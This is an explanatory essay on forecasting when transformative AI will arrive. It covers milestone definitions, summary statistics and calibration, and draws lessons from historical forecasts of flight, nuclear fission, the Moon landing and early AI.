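# Forecasting the Years Until Transformative AI, and Why Such Forecasts Often Fail

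## What a forecast of the time to transformative AI says

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Since the 1950s, scientists, engineers and professional forecasters have predicted when machines will do most of what people do, and most of the predicted dates that have already passed were wrong. The question still matters in practice because the answer determines how long people have to prepare.

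Researchers call such a forecast a timeline. It is a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the chance that some defined milestone will have arrived by then. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts build one from a survey. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, then combine the curves. The combined curve rises from near zero towards a ceiling, which stays below 100% if the forecasters think the milestone may never come.

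Nobody can check a timeline that lacks either a date or a clear milestone. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted an example of a missing date from *Superforecasting*, a book about people who predict unusually well. The signatories of an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, gave no time frame for their warning, so nobody could settle whether it had come true. Unclear milestones are more common in AI forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define "powerful AI" more exactly before it could put a probability (about 6%) on Anthropic's forecast.

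### The milestones, roughly from easier to harder

The automated coder is the nearest of the common milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition compares the two workforces as a whole, so people might still be better at some parts of programming when the milestone is reached.

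Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Exact definitions differ, so two forecasters whose AGI dates are years apart may expect much the same future. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) requires only that an AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter test for its standing panel, LEAP. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely abandons the term, but its nearest equivalent is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

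When a definition is loose, people can also disagree about whether the forecast event has already happened. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% of them answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). LEAP's organisers deal with this problem by asking when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

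High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also covers physical work. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding tasks such as jury service where being human is the qualification. Its instructions include "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Full automation of labour is the corresponding milestone for occupations. It is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says this milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, but that seems to be a misreading, since the survey is about whether occupations could be automated, not whether employers have automated them. Because occupations consist of tasks, this milestone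 should in principle be hardly more difficult than HLMI, but respondents put it far later. In the December 2024 survey round, reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date with even odds was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. The gap is partly due to the wording of the questions.

Transformative AI comes last in this list because it is an effect on society, which takes time to build up after the ability exists. But an AI that still failed at plumbing or nursing could transform society well before anyone achieved HLMI, so this order is not fixed.

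Harder milestones also don't reliably have later published dates. LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050, eight years after the survey's date for HLMI, although HLMI, meaning machines that outdo people at every task, would meet nearly all of LEAP's conditions for AGI. The two forecasts came from different people, who answered different questions more than a year apart.

### Median, mode and mean

Newspapers usually reduce a distribution to one year, commonly the median, the mode or the mean. The median is the date that AI is equally likely to arrive before or after. The mode is the single most likely date. The mean is the average of all possible dates, each weighted by its probability. The three are the same for a symmetrical bell curve, but they generally differ for AI timelines, which are lopsided because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but may be delayed for a very long time.

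Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project offers a clear case. In December 2025 Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Five years separate the first two dates, and more than fifty separate the last two. These three points do not determine the mean, but they do limit it. Even if every portion of probability sits at the earliest date it could occupy, the mean is

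0.1 × 2026 + 0.4 × 2027.5 + 0.4 × 2032.5 + 0.1 × 2085 ≈ 2035,

and any realistic spread puts it later. A small chance of a very long delay pulls the mean far to the right and barely touches the median. If the forecaster gives any probability at all to "never", the mean has no finite value, which is one good reason to report medians. (The numbers serve here only as an illustration. By November 2026, as the newsletter thezvi reports, Lifland and colleagues had moved to much earlier dates.)

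The mode usually falls before the median in a distribution of this shape. The June 2026 post in Astral Codex Ten puts AGI in 2031 in its most likely scenario and gives a median of 2034, with a 25% chance by 2027 and 75% by 2045. The 2031 date alone doesn't show that the author thinks AGI is more likely than not to come later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists several newspapers that compared the group's old mode with its new medians as if they were the same quantity.

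Some medians are conditional. LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional probability is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the later 2050s. This is approximate because multiplying a panel's medians isn't strictly valid, but the unconditional median is still several years later than the conditional one.

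### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten events given a 10% chance occurs. Calibration describes a collection of forecasts and hardly applies to a single one. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see half of all events arrive after their median dates, because the median is the date by which an event is given a 50% chance of happening.

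One missed date can be weak evidence against a forecast. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) relays the AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 2%, and an onlooker initially trusts the two equally. If the year passes without such a superintelligence, the onlooker's trust in Christiano should fall from 50% to about 40%, because Christiano gave that outcome a 67% chance and the sceptic gave it 98%. If the superintelligence does arrive, the odds should move to about seventeen to one in Christiano's favour.

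To compare forecasters over many questions, researchers often use the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. For the quiet year just described:

Christiano: (0.33 − 0)² ≈ 0.11; the sceptic: (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004.

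If the event had occurred, the scores would have been about 0.44 and 0.96. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all of these figures.)

The error is squared so that forecasters get the best score on average by stating the event's true probability. If an event has probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The score is of limited use for transformative AI, which will arrive once or not at all, because nobody can average over a single event. Forecasters can build up a record only on smaller questions with nearer dates, and skill on those may or may not carry over.

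### Why a date can recede without anyone having made a mistake

The same forecast can be correctly summarized as "20 years", "13.5 years" or "next year". If a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year, regardless of how many years have passed (a constant hazard), the mean wait is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years. The median is the number of years *n* for which 0.95ⁿ = 0.5, which is about 13.5. The chance of arrival within three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The single most likely year is the next one, because the breakthrough can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't already happened.

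As long as the breakthrough hasn't happened, the forecaster is in exactly the same position each January as the year before, so the expected date becomes one year later every year.

| Years passed without the event | Chance of getting this far | Median date, counted from the start | Mean date, counted from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | year 13.5 | year 20 |
| 10 | 60% | year 23.5 | year 30 |
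| 20 | 36% | year 33.5 | year 40 |

The forecaster was right all along, and the chance that twenty years would pass without transformative AI was more than one in three. But someone who looked only at the last column would see a forecaster who had twice pushed back the date by a decade.

The same example appears in the comments on a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that no clear signal will precede AGI. One reader imagines rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the roll that succeeds, so the person rolling knows that their last forecast will be too long but can't avoid the error. Another reader objected that AI, unlike a die, is something people can study.

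That objection has force, because a real forecaster does not know the yearly chance of the event, and years without it are evidence that the chance is low. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The chance for the first year is then 5.5%. After ten years without the event, the lower rate is much more plausible, and the chance for the next year falls to about 3.5%. In this case the expected date should move later by more than a year per year. Visible progress is evidence for an earlier date, and may be strong evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo also works at the AI Futures Project, which reports that his median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022 and late 2030 in January 2026. The passing of time alone cannot explain the shift of about four decades between the first two forecasts.

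Whether a forecast date that keeps moving later is a sign of error depends on the probability attached to it. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years, and repeats this each time it fails to arrive, the stated odds of four failures in a row are one in ten thousand. If a forecaster instead gives a 5% chance each year, the odds of the same twelve years passing without transformative AI are 54%.

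### Too early and too late

Anyone can see that a forecast date was too early once it passes, but no one can be sure that a date was too late until the event occurs, which may be decades after people have acted on the forecast. At any given time, a list of refuted AI predictions will therefore contain mostly predictions that were too early, regardless of which error is more common.

When forecasters expect AI progress to come later than it does, short-range forecasts reveal the error sooner. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast AI's software engineering ability for that year. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that by the following month the forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

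### Capability, spread and deliberate slowing

Most of the milestones above concern what AI could do, not how quickly offices, hospitals and factories will adopt it. Astral Codex Ten uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI does half of them. The post gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. It compares AI with the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from invaluable for most jobs to present in most of them. AI might spread faster, because a sufficiently capable system could install itself and train staff to use it. Regulation is the main reason to expect a longer gap.

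A forecaster can thus be right about the capability and badly wrong about its effect on daily life, or the reverse. LEAP's panel forecasts both. On average, its experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with agriculture as a "technology of the millennium" or higher, while their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that many of these experts think AI could transform society without first meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

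Finally, some forecasts assume that nobody slows development down. The AI Futures Project had been unclear on this point until its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which states that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The dates in the Astral Codex Ten post assume no international pause on AI research and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. The same post gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible for humans to stop. If they do, a later arrival will not count against these forecasts, and nobody will be able to score them.

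## Powered flight and nuclear fission, which their own makers thought distant

People who doubt that anyone can predict when transformative AI will arrive often cite two older inventions. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% in 1939, and he ran the first reactor in 1942. Both stories are roughly true, but the popular versions contain errors, some of which affect what can be inferred from them about AI.

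### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who owned a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, read everything they could find on flight and then built their first glider in 1900. When they tested it on the North Carolina coast, the results differed markedly from the published data, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Orville (2024). They returned in July 1901 with a larger glider, which flew as far as 389 feet but still produced too little lift, and they went home discouraged.

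There are three versions of what Wilbur said at that point. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he confessed in a 1908 speech that he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". He gave the speech at a banquet in Paris on 5 November, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. The chronology in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright* confirms the banquet and the medal, but not the words. In another account by Wilbur, reprinted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he predicted that people would fly some day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time prints that version as Wilbur's own prediction.

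The first two versions are roughly consistent, since Wilbur was 34 in 1901. The thousand years is probably an exaggeration. All three are later recollections of a private remark, and the best-known one is from Wilbur himself, who was joking at his own expense to the people giving him a medal.

Wilbur was much less gloomy in public. On 18 September 1901, weeks after leaving the dunes, he argued in a lecture to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), that designers had already partly solved the problems of wings and engines, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody learned to balance and steer them. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had watched that summer's flights, assured the brothers that nobody had ever achieved better results.

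The brothers found the cause of the poor lift within months. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

L = k × S × V² × C,

where L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet, V the airspeed in miles per hour, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The usual value of the constant k, 0.005, was more than a century old. The Wrights' own measurements gave about 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles per hour, the old value predicts a lift of 600 × C pounds and the new one 396 × C, which is a third less. Much of the remaining shortfall came from the shape of the wing, so the brothers built a small wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901 and tested up to 200 model wings in it. They designed their 1902 glider from the results and gave it a movable rudder, which let the pilot control the machine in all three directions of rotation. After more than 700 flights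 with it, they mainly lacked an engine and propellers.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, was the more famous contender. His machine, the Aerodrome, fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and failed again on 8 December. Two days after the first failure, a *New York Times* editorial put a working flying machine one to ten million years away. The editorial was more mockery than forecast, since its writer extrapolated from the time a wingless bird would need to evolve wings. On the day it appeared, Orville Wright wrote in his diary that he and his brother had begun assembling their machine. They flew it four times on 17 December, 69 days later. American Heritage reports that the first flight covered 120 feet and the last 852.

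### From "moonshine" to the Chicago reactor

Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, made his "moonshine" remark about atomic power at a British Association meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, but reports of what he said differ. According to *The Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History, he said that anyone who expects power from the transformation of atoms "is talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a longer wording that limits the claim to the means and knowledge of the day. In a 1939 biography of Rutherford, he doubts that anyone will ever control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale.

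The restricted claim was correct. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it released. In some retellings, Rutherford dismisses energy from fission, but nobody knew of fission until more than five years later.

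Leo Szilard, a physicist who had left Germany after Hitler came to power, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that he later realised, while crossing Southampton Row, that an element might emit two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and in a large enough lump of such an element each split would supply the neutrons for the next ones without an accelerator.

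Whether this works depends on *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes. After *n* steps, one split has led to *k*ⁿ splits. If *k* is 2, ten steps give about a thousand splits and twenty give about a million, as a physicist works out in an interview on Web of Stories. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out.

Szilard had the right mechanism, but he suspected the wrong element, beryllium, because an incorrect published figure for the mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He also considered testing all 92 elements, but he found the task boring and couldn't get anyone to pay for it. He had given up by late 1938, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That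 same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up their finding that neutrons split uranium.

Physicists could easily have found fission earlier. An account at the Nuclear Museum describes two near misses. When Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome in the mid-1930s, the thin sheet he had put over it to block unwanted particles also stopped the fission fragments. In Zurich, Paul Scherrer saw the fragments from thorium but concluded that his Geiger counter was faulty. A forecaster in 1934 who knew all the nuclear physics of the time could still have been wrong by years, because the date of the discovery depended partly on experimental details such as whether someone covered the sample with foil.

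Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 and cancelled his letter to the Admiralty. According to a history from OSTI, the US energy department's office for technical reports, he wrote that the discovery revived "all the hopes and fears" of 1934 and 1935. Even then he expected nuclear power to cost too much. Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard's colleague Isidor Rabi passed on Szilard's request to keep the subject quiet.

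Rabi and Szilard then went to ask Fermi what he meant. He told them there was a "remote possibility" that uranium emitted neutrons when it split, which could allow a chain reaction. When Rabi pressed him, he put this at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if the outcome may kill you. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* goes straight from Szilard's 1933 idea to this conversation, which makes Fermi seem to be rejecting the original idea. The two were more than five years apart, and fission was discovered in between.

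Other retellings get the forecast wrong. Fermi gave a probability that something was possible, not a date, and he spoke nearly four years before the first reactor, not three. The 10% may have referred mainly to whether fission releases neutrons at all, a question settled by 3 March, when Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons at Columbia University. Despite his low estimate, Fermi had meanwhile set up his own experiment to look for them. The only detailed account of the exchange comes from Szilard, who disagreed with Fermi about secrecy and recorded the story on tape about two decades later. Yudkowsky, whose 2017 essay relies on both the Wrights and Fermi, adds that Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years away, but concedes that he has no citation.

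Fermi's doubts were also more reasonable than they now look. That spring he, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water and concluded that the mixture would sustain a chain reaction. This time they were too optimistic. The physicist George Placzek pointed out to them that the water absorbed too many neutrons. In July Szilard calculated that graphite should work better, but the physicists needed money to buy it. When they asked a government committee for the money, the Army's representative said that it usually takes two wars to find out whether a new weapon is any good. Because of the wait for funds, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940.

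Funding came in 1940, first $6,000 and then a $40,000 contract. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, and reached a neutron multiplication factor (*k*) of about 1.0006.

### Why the last years can look like the first

The usual explanation for such errors is that not seeing how to do something feels the same two years before success as fifty years before. An inventor who lacks one essential idea knows it is missing but cannot tell how far off it is. The long argument over atomic energy, much of which Badash and colleagues document, fits this explanation well.

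| Date | Who | View of atomic energy | Years before the first reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Frederick Soddy, chemist | The earth is a store of explosives that may only need a detonator | 39 |
| 1914 | Rutherford | Controlling radioactive decay does not look promising at present | 28 |
| 1922 | Francis Aston, physicist | Its release may be humanity's greatest achievement | 20 |
| 1933 | Rutherford | Moonshine, with present means | 9 |
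| December 1938 | Szilard | Could not make a chain reaction work | 4 |
| January 1939 | Fermi | A 10% chance | 4 |

Rutherford held much the same view in 1933 as in 1914, although two-thirds of the wait had passed between those years. The optimists did no better at predicting the date. Someone who began preparing for atomic bombs when Soddy first warned of them would have waited 42 years.

A second part of the explanation is that the date of an invention depends on the first group to succeed, so the leading group's knowledge matters much more than the field's average. Suppose ten groups work independently, each with a 5% chance of success per year. A member of one group who judges by that group's difficulties will expect to wait 20 years. But the chance that at least one group succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the expected wait for the field is only two and a half years.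 The *New York Times* made roughly this mistake when it judged the prospects for flight by Langley's attempts. So did the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued in a magazine on 22 October 1903 that heavier-than-air flight was impossible.

This argument can't explain the errors of Wilbur Wright and Fermi, who were in the leading group. It implies only that most other people should have been even more surprised. In both cases, someone who knew less about the details judged better. Chanute had not built the 1901 glider, and Szilard was a lesser experimenter than Fermi. Working daily on the hardest part of a problem may teach people more about the obstacles than about how long it will take to overcome them.

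Secrecy, which is supposed to make forecasting harder by hiding the last steps, hid little before the first flight, since Wilbur had lectured on the brothers' experiments and Chanute had watched them. By October 1905 the Wrights could circle for half an hour at a time, American Heritage notes, yet most of the world did not believe in their machine until Wilbur flew it in France in 1908. The Henry Ford's *The Wrights* attributes the doubts to the brothers' secrecy. In *They Wouldn't Believe*, their biographer Fred Kelly instead blames disbelief, writing that eminent scientists had explained why flight was impossible and that acquaintances in Dayton were too embarrassed to mention the reports. Kelly's explanation fits 1904 and 1905 better, because the brothers were then flying over a pasture beside a trolley line.

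Secrecy mattered far more for fission, though only from 1940. Until then anyone could follow the subject in the journals, and Badash and colleagues found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939. That year, 1940, Columbia's physicists withheld Fermi's measurement of how few neutrons graphite absorbs. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and wrongly ruled out graphite for reactors. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

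### What two surprising stories can prove

Writers retell these stories because they are surprising. An inventor who said "fifty years" and was right, or who said it and never succeeded, does not make a surprising story. So the stories show that an expert can be badly wrong shortly before success, but not how often this happens.

The frequency makes a large difference. Suppose that experts say "decades away" in 80% of the cases where success really is decades away, and in 30% of the cases where it is only three years away. If an onlooker starts with a 10% chance that success is near, then hearing an expert say "decades" should reduce it to

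(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 4%.

The expert's opinion is then still worth having. If experts say "decades" equally often in both cases, it is worth nothing, and the onlooker should stay at 10%. Two anecdotes show only that the 30% in this example isn't zero. (The figures are invented. Nobody has collected the real ones for inventions in general.)

Badash and colleagues surveyed what scientists said about fission throughout 1939 and concluded that nuclear physicists in general thought its applications too distant to examine carefully. The physicists expected the next generation to build any weapon. Fermi's error was therefore typical of his field, which makes it more informative than a single remark would be, though the survey covers only one field in one year.

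Some early forecasts about flight were also too optimistic. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of January 1908, Wright recalls that the aviation enthusiasts Archdeacon, Santos-Dumont and Ferber had predicted that someone in France would surpass the brothers' feats within three months. Two years later nobody had. Wright held to his own prediction that an independent solution would take at least five years, despite claiming in the Paris speech that he had given up predicting after 1903. He was probably too pessimistic again. Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in France that same month, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909, although Wright could have objected that Farman's machine was barely controllable and that Blériot had been able to study the Wrights' designs by then.

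### Szilard's foresight and the Moon landing

Szilard foresaw the possibility of nuclear weapons early. By 1934 he had worked out that a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, understood that it could lead to bombs, and begun trying to keep it secret. He owed part of this to H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity almost exactly right and put a war with atomic bombs in 1956, eleven years too late. But Szilard predicted a chain reaction only if some element released more neutrons than it absorbed. He had no idea when anyone would find that element, and he gave up the search just as Hahn and Strassmann found it. His advantage over Fermi in 1939 was mostly in how he responded to a small probability. He recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing the possibility down and to Szilard meant taking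 precautions as if it were real.

On 25 May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade ended. The United States then had about fifteen minutes of human spaceflight experience, none of it in orbit. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline, even though a fire in 1967 had killed three astronauts and halted crewed flights for about twenty months.

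Apollo's engineers had an enormous amount to build, but they didn't need any new discoveries in physics. They could already use Newton's laws to calculate the route to the Moon and roughly how large a rocket they needed. Kennedy's date was also a goal rather than an onlooker's prediction. Congress funded the effort to meet it, and NASA received more than 4% of federal spending in its peak year.

The nuclear project became predictable in the same way once its physicists knew what to build. In January 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the work at Chicago, set a secret timetable that called for a chain reaction by January 1943 and a bomb by January 1945. The chain reaction came a month early, and the first bomb test came about half a year late. Three years before Compton's timetable, the leading physicists had disagreed about whether a chain reaction was possible.

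The comparison with AI depends on whether present methods need only more computing power and engineering to produce transformative AI, or whether someone still has to make a discovery. In the first case, a forecaster can extrapolate from budgets and measured progress, much as Compton could in 1942. In the second, the date is as uncertain as that of the chain reaction was in 1938, however much companies spend. Even when engineers know how to do something, they may not do it on schedule. In 2004, President George W. Bush set a goal of returning Americans to the Moon by 2020. NASA had already landed astronauts there six times, but funding fell short and the agency missed the date.

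## The first predictions of human-level AI, from the 1950s to the 1970s

Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi overestimated how long success would take, but several founders of artificial intelligence underestimated it. In the 1950s and 1960s they predicted that machines would rival human intelligence within about a generation. Writers still quote these predictions as a reason to distrust newer forecasts. Some of the predictions are milder in their original context, and a journalist may have invented the most extreme one.

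### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon spoke in Pittsburgh at a banquet of operations researchers, who apply mathematics to management. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, with whom he wrote some of the first AI programs. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints them.

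| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997 | 30 years |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1976 at the earliest, depending on what counts | At least 9 years |
| Critics will find considerable aesthetic value in music written by a computer | No clear date | Unknown |
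| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about programs | Probably still not true | At least 59 years |

Whether and when the prediction about a theorem came true depends on what counts as "discovering" one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using about 1,200 hours of computing time to check some 1,500 cases. But they had designed the proof themselves, and mathematicians had been attempting the problem since the nineteenth century. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that people had failed to prove for more than 60 years, in about eight days. The program found the proof, but a human had supplied the statement. In the early 2000s, Colton concluded in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that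 mathematicians accepted as important. By 2026 AI was solving research-level problems in mathematics on its own, but people had posed those problems too.

Simon's prediction about music was either almost true when he made it or too vague to check. He told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and that a competent judge found the results interesting.

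Simon set no deadline for the largest claim in the talk, that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He also warned that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he was describing, but people rarely quote this caveat.

### Simon's twenty years and Good's 1978

Simon's other famous prediction was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965, as many writers do. But Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980.

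In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs because of comparative advantage. Even if a machine is twice as good as a person at moving earth, its owner will use it for accounting if it is fifty times better at that, and a person will move the earth. Simon thought people would keep the largest advantage in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unusual problem, and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser infers that Simon may not have meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is partly right, because HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task, and Simon expected people to stay competitive at some. But comparative advantage doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do, and that claim was badly wrong in 1980.

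The British mathematician I. J. Good stated his uncertainty more carefully. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. The guess was conditional on someone building one within a century, which Good thought more likely than not. In 1962 Good predicted 1978, at a cost of 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 the predicted date was 1994, plus or minus ten years. The expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24, apparently because Good had learned that the problem was harder than it looked.

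### What Minsky said, and what *Life* printed

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time, and he died in 2016. He made a bolder prediction in a 1967 book, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline for this prediction was between 1992 and 1997.

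The best-known version is much more extreme. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article, Darrach (1970) quotes Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, reach genius level a few months later, and have "incalculable" powers soon after that. Darrach adds that other researchers thought this a little wishful and commonly said "give us 15 years".

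Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal, but Muehlhauser could not find a copy. There are good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach's article opens with an eyewitness account of the robot Shakey rolling down a corridor at about four miles per hour, finding a ramp and using it to push a block off a platform. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of Shakey, later said that his team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything to Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

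Minsky's own later account is not fully reliable either. In an interview published in 1997, he said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent machine in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, by which time the mood had changed. So nobody can be sure what Minsky expected in 1970. Neither the quotation nor his colleagues' estimate of fifteen years, which comes from the same reporter, should count as evidence. But his 1967 book is enough to show that he was too optimistic.

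### Why small successes misled them

These researchers had results to extrapolate from. Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written a program, the Logic Theory Machine, that proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. One of its proofs was more elegant than the original. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play far better than he did. Someone who had seen computers go from arithmetic to logic proofs in a few years could reasonably expect them to go much further in ten.

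The difficulty was that the methods got exponentially more expensive as the problems grew. A chess program of the time looked at each move it could make, each possible reply, and so on, then chose the move with the best result against the best replies. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 35ᵈ positions:

- 2 moves: about 1,200 positions
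- 4 moves: about 1.5 million
- 6 moves: about 1.8 billion

A computer a thousand times as fast can therefore look only about two moves further ahead. Programmers found ways to skip many positions, but the number left to search still grew exponentially. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, called this "combinatorial explosion" the natural enemy of everyone in the field.

One of Michie's examples shows why faster computers were not enough. The problem is to cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed, using 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares. A program that tries one arrangement after another faces an enormous number of them, and on a larger board it could not finish in any practical amount of time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino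 covers one of each, so the task is impossible. Michie wrote that nobody had yet devised a program that could invent such a helpful way of looking at a problem.

Programmers could supply the necessary knowledge themselves if the subject was narrow enough. DENDRAL, a program for identifying molecules, started from 11,428,365 possible structures for one compound. Rules about chemical stability and data from a mass spectrometer reduced them to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left only one. Everyday language requires far more knowledge. In the sentence "The councilmen refused the women a permit to demonstrate because they feared violence," "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared violence" is changed to "advocated revolution," "they" refers to the women. To tell the difference, a program needs to know something about politics, and the next sentence may require knowledge of a different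 subject.

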